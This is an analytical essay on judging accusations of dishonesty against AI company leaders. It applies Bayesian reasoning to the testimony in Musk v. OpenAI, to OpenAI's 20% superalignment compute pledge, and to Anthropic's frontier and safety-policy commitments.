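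An accuser's interest matters because it makes an accusation more likely even when the charge is false. Suppose a disinterested engineer would accuse a company 30% of the time if the charge were true and 5% if it were false, while a rival would do so 60% of the time if true and 40% if false. The engineer's accusation would multiply the odds that the charge is true by 6, compared with 1.5 for the rival's.

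A rival's motives matter much less when the evidence is an authentic document. A New Yorker investigation of OpenAI used more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked there, according to Tech Brew. Amodei now runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which is a good reason to discount anything he says about OpenAI today. But he wrote the notes before Anthropic existed, so competition can't have shaped them, though it could have affected which pages reached a reporter. The notes also record one person's view, and he may already have been in dispute with his colleagues when he wrote them.

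Campaigners' judgements also deserve different treatment from the facts they report. Axios pointed out that the panel behind the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index includes several prominent people with serious worries about advanced AI, among them Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Their views probably affect whether a company gets a C or a D, but have little effect on a finding that it deleted a commitment from its website, because anyone can compare the two versions.

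Accusations from people who stand to gain still deserve some weight. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), a study of large American companies, found that monetary rewards made people significantly more likely to expose fraud. The discount for self-interest also applies to a company's defence, because its spokesperson has at least as much to gain from being believed as its critics do.

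### Can you use a liar's forecast?

The British writer Dan Davies argued in a 2004 blog post that some statements deserve no weight. He gave three maxims from business school: good ideas don't need lots of lies to win public acceptance, fibbers' forecasts are worthless, and organisations that never audit past forecasts get the projects they deserve. He credited these maxims for his political analysis, including his early scepticism about the case for the Iraq War.

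Davies's maxim about forecasts is that if you doubt a forecaster's integrity, you can't use the forecast even as a starting point to adjust from. Bayes' rule explains why. Suppose an executive who wants to launch a model predicts that one user in 10,000 will get around its safeguards, and a sceptic doubles the figure to be safe. If the executive would have given the same figure whether the true number was one or 500 in 10,000, the prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it isn't evidence for either number over the other. The sceptic would do better to start from the record of similar models than to double the executive's figure.

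The rule goes too far when we know the direction of the lie. If the same executive, who has every reason to understate the number, predicts that 100 users in 10,000 will get around the safeguards, the true figure is probably at least that high. A good record of past errors also helps. If five earlier predictions by the same person were each half the real figure, it is sensible to double the sixth. Auditing past predictions, as Davies's own maxim advises, is the way to find such a pattern.

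Davies's rule was about people who make forecasts for projects they want. Roblog's *Dan Davies's one-minute MBA* (2023) stretches it to mean that you shouldn't trust anything a proven liar tells you. That version would exclude a liar's confession, which is often excellent evidence, and any claim a reader can check without trusting the speaker.

Commenters debated Davies's maxim about good ideas in a Hacker News thread that sedev started, *Good ideas do not need lots of lies* (2026). Davies had learned it in an accounting class about stock options, which companies were giving to staff without counting them as an expense. The lecturer argued that if options were so wonderful, companies would be eager to show the cost. One commenter objected that companies now count options as an expense and still like them, so people had lied about a good idea. Others answered that the lie concerned the accounts,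 not whether options motivate staff, and questioned the commenter's evidence that companies with options had done better. A lie about a project is still a reason to be more suspicious of it, but it doesn't prove that the project is bad.

The hard part of applying this rule to AI developers is deciding who counts as a fibber. If unproven allegations are enough, an accuser can use them to dismiss the company's denial and then treat the lack of a credible denial as further proof, which counts the same allegations twice. Many people also speak for a company, and a false statement by its lobbyist is a weak reason to reject a technical forecast by its engineers. The rule works best when applied to a particular speaker with documented false statements on the same subject, and it applies to critics with such a record too.

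### The two-worlds argument

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, those facts may fit more than one kind of company. Commenting on Mikhail Samin's post about Anthropic, one reader described two scenarios that both fit the incidents Samin had collected. In one, Anthropic still pursues its mission, and its leaders had good reasons for what they did and explained them honestly to staff. In the other, the leaders no longer reliably pursue the mission, and they use their persuasiveness and inside knowledge to convince staff that they do. The reader wanted employees to keep both possibilities in mind and plan for the worse one. Samin said this wasn't the point of his post.

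The argument is a good reason not to be certain, because an employee would have heard a convincing explanation in either world. But incidents that are compatible with both worlds could still be several times more likely in the worse one, and if they are, they should shift people's opinions.

Another reader objected that the original pair of worlds left out the most plausible one, in which Anthropic's leaders mean well but hold biased beliefs, report things in self-serving ways without noticing, or fail to supervise people who care less about the mission. This reader thought coordinated deception very unlikely, partly because the company employs many people who left OpenAI in protest at similar conduct. Samin agreed that the original pair wasn't the most helpful.

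Invented numbers show how much the missing world matters.

| What the company is like | Probability before | Chance of such incidents | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with good reasons for what it did | 50% | 20% | 24% |
| Well-meaning but biased or careless | 40% | 60% | 57% |
| Deceitful | 10% | 80% | 19% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two numbers before it, divided by the sum of those products for all three rows. The incidents nearly double the probability of deceit, but the company is still three times as likely to be well-meaning but biased or careless as to be deceitful. If we delete the middle row and keep the other two in the same proportion, the probability of deceit after the incidents is 44%. An accuser who ignores bias and carelessness will therefore conclude too often that companies are lying.

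Records of what a company's leaders privately believed would help distinguish deceit from bias far more than additional incidents of the same kind. More incidents would help little, because biased and deceitful companies produce them at similar rates. If the leaders' emails from before a decision contain the same reasons they later gave staff, deceit becomes much less likely, even if the reasons were bad.

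## Did OpenAI's chief executive mislead his board and colleagues?

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made an unusual number of private records public. Thousands of pages of evidence were released before the trial, according to a Verge article copied in TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). They included parts of the depositions (sworn pretrial interviews by lawyers) of Sam Altman and most of the people involved in his 2023 dismissal.

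OpenAI's board said Altman had not been candid with it, but most of the specific incidents in the evidence concern what he told other executives. Accounts of the affair often merge these two accusations, though one could be true and the other false.

### The dismissal and the return

Four directors voted Altman out on Friday 17 November 2023. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and the other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, didn't work for the company. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, which he chaired, and he resigned as president. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, briefly took over as chief executive. The board's announcement gave no example of what Altman had concealed, and conspiracy theories spread at once, according to another Verge article, copied in The Verge Today's *Mira murati sam altman musk trial ouster* (2026).

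The directors misjudged how the staff would react. Sutskever later testified that he hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way", but the vast majority signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and much of the company threatened to leave. On 21 November the board agreed to take him back. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### Murati and the deployment safety board

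Murati made the most specific charge. In a video deposition that jurors saw on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

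After speaking with Altman, Murati checked his account with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to a Verge report copied in TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026). She found that what the two men were saying was "not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

Murati therefore has first-hand knowledge of two conversations, one with Altman and one with Kwon. The charge of lying depends on a third, between Altman and Kwon or someone else in the legal department. Kwon might have told Altman that the model probably didn't need a review, and Altman might have passed this on to Murati as a firm decision. His statement would then have been false, and deceptive if he didn't care whether it was accurate, but that would be a much smaller offence than inventing a legal opinion. Kwon might also have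 changed his mind between talking to Altman and talking to Murati. Messages between Kwon and Altman from that week would settle more than further testimony from Murati.

Altman answered charges like this one in general terms, saying he disagreed with the witnesses who depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

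Murati also had broader criticisms. She was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether, by autumn 2023, she thought Altman was honest, she paused for a long time and said, "Not always." She also called her criticism "completely management related".

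Some of her complaints were more than a year old by the time of the dismissal. In September 2022 she wrote Altman a private memo about "constant panic" over projects and people, and about trying to do everything fast, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Because she wrote it at the time, the memo is good evidence that she found him a difficult manager long before anyone was suing. But the passages Reuters quoted describe chaos rather than dishonesty.

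Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, which is a reason to treat her claims about Altman with some caution. Her new role can't fully explain those claims, because she was already passing material about him to Sutskever in 2023, while she still worked at OpenAI.

### Sutskever's 52 pages

Sutskever wrote on the first page of a 52-page memo to the three outside directors that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the directors had asked him for screenshots to support what he had already told them in conversation. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

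At Sutskever's deposition on 1 October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy went through the memo and asked where its contents had come from. Sutskever said most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

| Subject in the memo | Sutskever's source | Person he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| What Altman told Murati about the safety board | Murati, with screenshots | Jason Kwon |
| Why Altman left an earlier job | Murati, repeating what another executive, Brad Lightcap, had told her | Brad Lightcap |
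| Alleged retaliation after Murati gave Altman feedback | Screenshots from Murati | Diane Yoon, who attended some of their meetings |
| Conflicting messages about how the company would be run | Partly his own dealings with Altman | |

Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to speak to these people, and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo, the model in the safety-board incident, to the board for review. Sutskever replied that he had thought he knew, but now realised he had only heard about it second-hand. He said no new facts had changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

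For the safety-board incident, the memo and Murati's testimony count as one source. The memo's length doesn't strengthen the evidence, but the screenshots might if they show Altman's or Kwon's own words from the time.

The last row of the table is different because Sutskever witnessed half of what it describes. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Eddy asked whether he had perceived that as lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected, the two lawyers argued about whether the questioning had gone on too long, and Sutskever never answered. Someone who tells two people different things may be deceiving one of them, but he may also have changed his mind between meetings, or dislike conflict so much that he lets each person believe what they hoped to hear.

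One way to tell these apart is to check whom the errors helped. If Altman often misreported what others had said, and the errors nearly always helped him get what he wanted, honest confusion is a poor explanation. The memo can't show whether this was the case, because Sutskever chose its screenshots, in his words, to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He was unlikely to include occasions when Altman reported things accurately, or made errors that hurt his own interests.

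Sutskever founded a rival AI company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024. But he still has a financial interest in OpenAI that has grown in value since he left, and he thinks OpenAI is probably paying his lawyers. He could lose money by giving testimony that damages OpenAI's chief executive, so his testimony is closer to a statement against interest than an ordinary rival's accusation would be. At the trial he confirmed the memo's central charge and said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

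### The directors' reasons

Only the directors could say whether Altman had misled the board itself. In video testimony, Toner said that the dismissal had no single cause and that the directors had talked about "a pattern of behavior" that was "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She said her starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns. McCauley also testified about the decision to dismiss Altman.

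Toner and McCauley could see for themselves how Altman dealt with the board, so their evidence on that doesn't depend on Murati. Their conclusions about his treatment of other executives probably do depend on her, at least in part, because they had read Sutskever's memo. Toner's phrase is also too general for a reader to check.

Toner may have had a personal reason to think badly of Altman by November 2023, after a dispute over an article she had published in October. Sutskever remembered the article as praising Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, although he later voted with her against Altman. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving.

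Sutskever also testified that, on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger, and the talks ended almost immediately. The talks are weak evidence about the directors' motives for the dismissal, because they came after the vote, when OpenAI seemed to be collapsing.

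### What Altman told Congress

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". He later acknowledged that he had held small indirect stakes through investment funds, and critics have accused him of misleading Congress.

This charge is unusual because nobody disputes what Altman said, only whether it was false and whether that mattered. "Equity" often means shares held directly, and a small stake in a fund is easy to forget. If the stake was as small as Altman has described it, knowing about it would hardly have changed a senator's opinion of his motives, so the omission probably wasn't material.

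His other investments raise a more serious question. Trial documents showed that he had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI, according to The Standard. Axios names the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, whose board he chaired until recently. Someone with such holdings can gain from OpenAI's growth without owning any of it. An answer about equity could therefore be accurate and still leave listeners with the false impression that he had no money at stake, which would be paltering. To prove that, an accuser would need evidence that Altman foresaw the false impression, as well as evidence of what the investments were worth in 2023, not at the time of the trial.

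Altman testified that he generally recused himself when he might have a conflict of interest. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after Altman's return, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts and had sent the board a note listing them before it updated its policy. Taylor's evidence is first-hand, but he joined the board too late to know what Altman told the previous directors.

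### Who spoke up for Altman?

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that in all his direct experience of Altman, "I feel that he's been honest with me." This testimony is first-hand and sworn, but it is only weak evidence that Altman didn't mislead others. If an executive misleads one colleague in five, the other four could truthfully say what Achiam said, compared with all five if the executive misleads nobody. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which lowers a 50% probability that the executive misleads colleagues to about 44%. The effect is even smaller if OpenAI's lawyers knew in advance what Achiam would say. His testimony is also compatible with Murati's complaint, which was that Altman treated different people differently.

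OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters during the trial that Musk's team had resorted to "character assassination" instead of showing evidence for its claims. As a criticism of the lawsuit, this is partly fair, since what Altman told Murati in 2023 has little bearing on what he had promised Musk years earlier. But it doesn't rebut Murati's account, which could be true even if it is irrelevant to Musk's case.

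Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed eight witnesses who said Altman had misled or lied to others. But one was Musk, who was suing Altman, and the testimony of at least two others, Murati and Sutskever, overlaps heavily, so the list contains fewer than eight independent accounts.

Murati and Sutskever also both supported Altman's return, but neither withdrew the charge of dishonesty when explaining why. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and acknowledged that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive despite her concerns, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Sutskever said he signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and has also said that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Their support is evidence that they thought OpenAI was more likely to survive with Altman than without him. It also makes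 Murati a more credible witness, because someone inventing charges to get rid of Altman would be unlikely to have wanted him to stay.

The staff letter is even weaker evidence, because most employees had no way of knowing what Altman told the board, and all of them had reason to fear for their jobs.

### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose access to everyone's messages could have settled several of these questions. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board.

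WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. It found that they had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. It also found that they had moved fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Sutskever's deposition supports the finding about haste, since he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

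That phrase means only that the board did not have to dismiss Altman. This could be true even if he had misled people several times, so the phrase is far from a finding that he was honest. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's original announcement "accurately recounted" its decision and rationales, and that announcement gave Altman's lack of candour as the reason. WilmerHale may have meant only that this was the directors' real reason, or it may have meant that they were also right about him. The narrower reading seems safer, and it fits what Taylor told reporters, that the review had found the old board "acted in good faith", as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) recounted.

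OpenAI has never published a full report, and it isn't clear that one exists. OODA Loop wrote at the time that the lawyers had submitted their report, but OpenAI's summary mentions only that they briefed the committee several times.

Secrecy has a reasonable defence, because employees speak more freely to investigators if their boss will never read what they said, and a written account of everyone's conduct would have helped anyone planning to sue. Sutskever, who had little reason to flatter the new board, testified that he knew of nothing to make him doubt the independence of Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors Eddy named when she asked about the committee. He said he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself. When the review ended, the company created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy.

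But outsiders have only a summary, which OpenAI's own committee released after the company had rehired Altman. The summary names no incident and doesn't show what Kwon told Altman or whether WilmerHale asked, so the review deserves almost no weight on whether Altman misled Murati. It deserves considerable weight on whether the directors had a hidden motive, because the lawyers saw far more than anyone else and reached a conclusion that partly favours the people OpenAI had just removed.

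### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026, a month before the witnesses testified, The New Yorker published an article of more than 16,000 words by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on whether Altman could be trusted. They used internal memos and interviews. Altman gave them numerous interviews, according to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), so it would be unfair to call their method one-sided.

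Farrow and Marantz described the memos that Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others compiled as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). "Alleged" is the right word because reporters can establish that a memo is genuine and that its author believed it, but the memo may still repeat a rumour, as Sutskever's deposition shows.

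Sutskever's memo features in both the article and the trial, so it should count as evidence only once. Amodei's notes are more useful as corroboration, because he left OpenAI before the end of 2020 and couldn't have relied on what Murati told Sutskever in 2023. If his notes record first-hand incidents of the same kind, two senior people formed a similar opinion of Altman in different periods, and a single misunderstanding between Murati and Kwon can't explain both. Readers still have to trust that Farrow and Marantz chose fairly from the notes.

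### What the verdict in Musk v. OpenAI decided

Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying a promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit. He dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki. The two remaining claims were breach of charitable trust (misusing an organisation Musk had given money to for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (profiting from it unfairly).

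On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Before the verdict, both the judge and Musk's lawyer, Molo, had described the case as a test of credibility. Molo said of Altman in his closing argument, "If you don't believe him, they cannot win." But the verdict does not show whether the jurors believed Altman. The verdict form shows that they answered only the questions about timing and never reached the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

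Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", which fairly describes how narrow the decision was. But in the same message he wrote that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and the court did not decide whether they had.

Musk's lawsuit was about promises concerning OpenAI's structure, not what Altman told the directors or Murati in 2023, so even a full victory for Musk would not have settled whether Altman misled the board. Once the fraud claims were no longer in the case, the jurors had even less need to decide what anyone knew to be false.

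Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing of his claims was a question of fact, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). A brief search in December 2026 found no later news of the appeal.

### How well does the evidence support each charge?

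The evidence is strong that several senior colleagues stopped trusting what Altman told them. They said so under oath, and some had written it down before he was dismissed. The evidence that he knowingly told any of them something false is much weaker, because it comes mostly from people who didn't witness the conversation that would prove it.

In the table, a charge is "documented" if a record from the time shows it, "sworn" if a witness testified to it, and "reported" if the public knows of it mainly through journalists. It is "disputed" if Altman or OpenAI denies it, or if other evidence conflicts with it. Many charges have more than one grade.

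| Charge | Grade | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had exempted a model from safety review | Sworn, first-hand in part; disputed | What the lawyers told Altman |
| Altman told different executives opposite things | Sworn by Murati and Sutskever; disputed | Whether he meant to deceive them or had changed his mind |
| Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" | Memo documented; contents largely second-hand; disputed | Accounts from the people Sutskever did not ask |
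| Altman was not candid with the board | Sworn by Toner; disputed | Specific statements, with dates, that outsiders can check |
| Altman misled Congress about his equity | Words documented; deception disputed | Whether he foresaw a false impression |
| Altman hid conflicts of interest | Investments documented; concealment disputed | What he told the board before November 2023 |
| Amodei's notes record earlier deceptions | Reported; disputed | Replies from the others who were present |
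| Altman and Brockman betrayed a promise to Musk | Sworn by Musk; disputed | A ruling on the substance, which the court never made |

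## When is a dropped safety promise a deception?

The jurors in Musk's lawsuit never reached the question of whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him. Critics accuse AI developers of breaking many other promises, mostly public ones about safety. A broken promise is usually easier to prove than a lie, because anyone can compare what the company said with what it did afterwards. Making a promise without intending to keep it is promissory fraud under American law, but courts generally won't infer that a promise was insincere just because it was broken.

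A sincere promise can also become deceptive. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for six months, then cuts the time to two months and tells nobody. Its managers know that customers still believe it tests for six months, and they don't correct them.

Four questions separate these cases:

1. Was there a promise, in what words, and to whom?
2. Did the company keep it?
3. Did the speaker mean it at the time?
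4. Did the company announce the change?

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote to superintelligence alignment 20% of the computing power, or compute, that it had "secured to date". The announcement called the new team the company's main research bet, but added that "we expect many teams to contribute".

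This was clearly a material promise, because the same page invited researchers to apply for jobs on the team. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He left out "secured to date", and the omission matters a lot because the company's computing power was growing fast.

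The pledge also didn't say how quickly OpenAI would provide the computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said that the team never learned how the company would calculate the figure. The source gave three possible readings. Each number in the table is a percentage of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The exact split in the last row is only an example.

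| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including the "flex" capacity that researchers could seek between quarterly budgets. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

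Two people who resigned from OpenAI have said something similar under their own names. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers left after struggling to get the resources they needed. Either man could be among Kahn's anonymous sources, so these accounts may not be fully independent. But nobody at OpenAI has publicly given a different figure for what the team received.

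The 1–2% share that The New Yorker later reported was also on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. A share that small would break the pledge on the first reading in the table and probably on the second, but it would be on schedule for the third. The figure's meaning also depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 1–2% of all the compute OpenAI had by 2024, and that total had, hypothetically, tripled since the pledge, the team would have received 3–6% of the July 2023 amount, which is around the level of the second reading.

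Reading the pledge as allowing late delivery doesn't justify OpenAI's treatment of the team, though, because the company disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months. After that, OpenAI could keep the pledge only by giving the computing power to others working on the same problem.

Kahn's sources gave differing accounts of the shortage, which bear on whether OpenAI meant its promise. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. Others said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about chips. On these accounts, it looks as though OpenAI made the promise sincerely before the team lost the person who could defend it. But one source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would fit better with a promise that nobody had planned to keep. An internal budget from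 July 2023 would help to settle the question. If OpenAI's leaders announced the 20% without working out where it would come from, that would be closer to recklessness than to a change of mind.

OpenAI gave its main answer to a group of senators, who had asked the company in July 2024 to describe its steps towards dedicating 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, or to state the real percentage (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). His letter said that OpenAI had meant the commitment from the start to cover safety work throughout the company rather than a single team's. Altman posted that "as we said last july" OpenAI was committed to giving at least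 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

Kwon was right that the pledge had never belonged to a single team. But in its 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised the computing power for superintelligence alignment and described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. The later phrase "safety efforts" covers both, which made the promise much easier to keep. Altman's post also left out "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger. The senators had asked about "AI safety" in general, which partly excuses Kwon's wording, but Altman presented the broader version as what OpenAI had said the year before.

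There is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI failed the team, but only weak evidence that it made the pledge in bad faith. The 2024 restatement is a better candidate for deception than the pledge itself, because Kwon and Altman told the public that the promise had always meant something it hadn't clearly meant, though they may have believed their own reading.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

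OpenAI put its pledge in writing, but the best-known allegation of a broken promise at Anthropic is based on private conversations with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Mikhail Samin's 2025 post about Anthropic collects three accounts. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away believing that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Samin says that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, recalled understanding from a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022 that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only "second-best" ones and wait for a competitor to move first. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its peers on most common tests.

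These accounts are weaker evidence than three signed statements would be. Moskovitz's original comment is no longer online, and Samin relies on someone who saw it before it disappeared. Gwern wrote that he had the same impression "everyone else seems to have", so other people's accounts may have shaped his memory. Samin says it's unclear whether Gwern took Amodei's words as a commitment or as a description of a plan. The only public report of Singh's view is Samin's, and he doesn't identify his source.

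Some Anthropic employees explain it differently. One person who raised Moskovitz's account with them at a social event recalled them saying that holding back had never been "an explicit commitment", though it had been the company's practical priority for a while. These replies are also second-hand, and employees who weren't in the room with the investors can't know what Amodei told them.

The same person then listed six possible explanations, which Samin quotes. Each would leave different traces.

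| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The listeners read too much into his words | Notes from the meetings that record hedges such as "for now"; other investors who heard no promise |
| He explained himself badly, by accident | Listeners who disagree about the policy in ways that didn't help Anthropic |
| He meant it and later changed his mind | Internal plans from 2022 to hold models back, and a later decision to stop |
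| He deliberately chose reassuring but loose words | Messages about how to phrase the policy; firmer assurances to investors than to staff |
| He lied | Plans from 2022 to release the most capable model as soon as possible |
| He was fooling himself | Private notes with the same assurance, but no plan for keeping it under pressure |

Because three people had similar impressions, it is less likely that they read too much into what they heard, especially if Moskovitz and Singh formed theirs separately. But Amodei could easily have given all three that impression unintentionally, by describing the policy in the same loose way each time.

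Anthropic's conduct before 2024 is evidence that its promise was not a plain lie. The company wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. That was months before ChatGPT appeared, so Anthropic probably gave up a good deal by holding it back. Gwern noted that the first two public versions of Claude also fitted the policy, since both were weaker than OpenAI's best model. This counts for less, because Anthropic may have been unable to build anything better.

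In a March 2024 comment, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described the company's older strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. The newer strategy, he said, was to write firm safety commitments and then build and release whatever they allowed. This supports the third explanation, since the older strategy was a loose policy rather than a firm promise.

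The evidence best fits a sincere policy that Amodei described loosely, investors heard as a promise, and Anthropic later replaced. Deliberate vagueness is also possible, because it would have produced the same three impressions and the same early conduct. If an investor asked in 2023 whether the policy still held and was reassured, the date of that conversation would matter more than another account of what Amodei said in 2022.

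Anthropic does worse on the fourth question. Once its leaders decided to compete at the frontier, they had a reason to correct the impression, at least with the investors who held it. Samin found no clear public acknowledgement that the policy had changed. The writer who proposed the six explanations thought that even an accidental misunderstanding was serious for someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. That seems a fair criticism of how careful Anthropic was, though an accidental misunderstanding would not be a deception.

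### Anthropic's changes to its safety framework

A safety framework is a better test of a company's promises, because anyone can compare its written versions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own tests and safeguards. Anthropic committed not to train or release a model without the safeguards for its level.

Samin lists several later changes:

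- **A plan for pausing.** The October 2023 version committed Anthropic to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. Later versions left this out, and Samin says the changelog, the list of changes that comes with each version, never mentioned it.
- **Tests for the next level.** Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. It dropped the promise in October 2024. According to Samin, it acknowledged this only in the following version, whose changelog wrongly listed it as a new change.
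- **Theft by insiders.** In May 2025, a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed a security requirement. The new text no longer required protection against theft of the model by employees who had any access to the systems that process it.

Leaving the first two changes out of a changelog is more troubling than publishing no changelog, because readers reasonably assume that a list of changes includes the important ones, so an omission can give them a false belief. But the old and new texts were both public, and an outsider found the second change by comparing them, so this was a poor way to hide anything. Carelessness could plausibly explain one omission. It becomes less plausible if the changelogs reported every change that strengthened a promise and omitted only those that weakened one, which somebody could check in an afternoon.

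Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported a much larger change in February 2026, when Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises such delays "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to make commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead, and that stopping by itself wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also added regular public reports on risk.

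Anthropic published this change and gave a reason, so it passes the fourth question. But the new promise is much harder to test than the old one, because it depends on whether the company's leaders believed they had a significant lead. An outsider can't check that as easily as whether the company paused.

Competition is also an awkward reason for dropping a promise to pause. Anthropic's leaders knew in 2023 that they had rivals, and a promise to pause only matters when pausing means giving something up. If they already thought they would pause only while ahead, they should have said so then. The best reply is that they expected others to follow. Time had earlier reported Amodei's hope that the policy would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies, but binding regulation did not arrive in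 time. A leader with that expectation could have made the promise sincerely and regretted it later.

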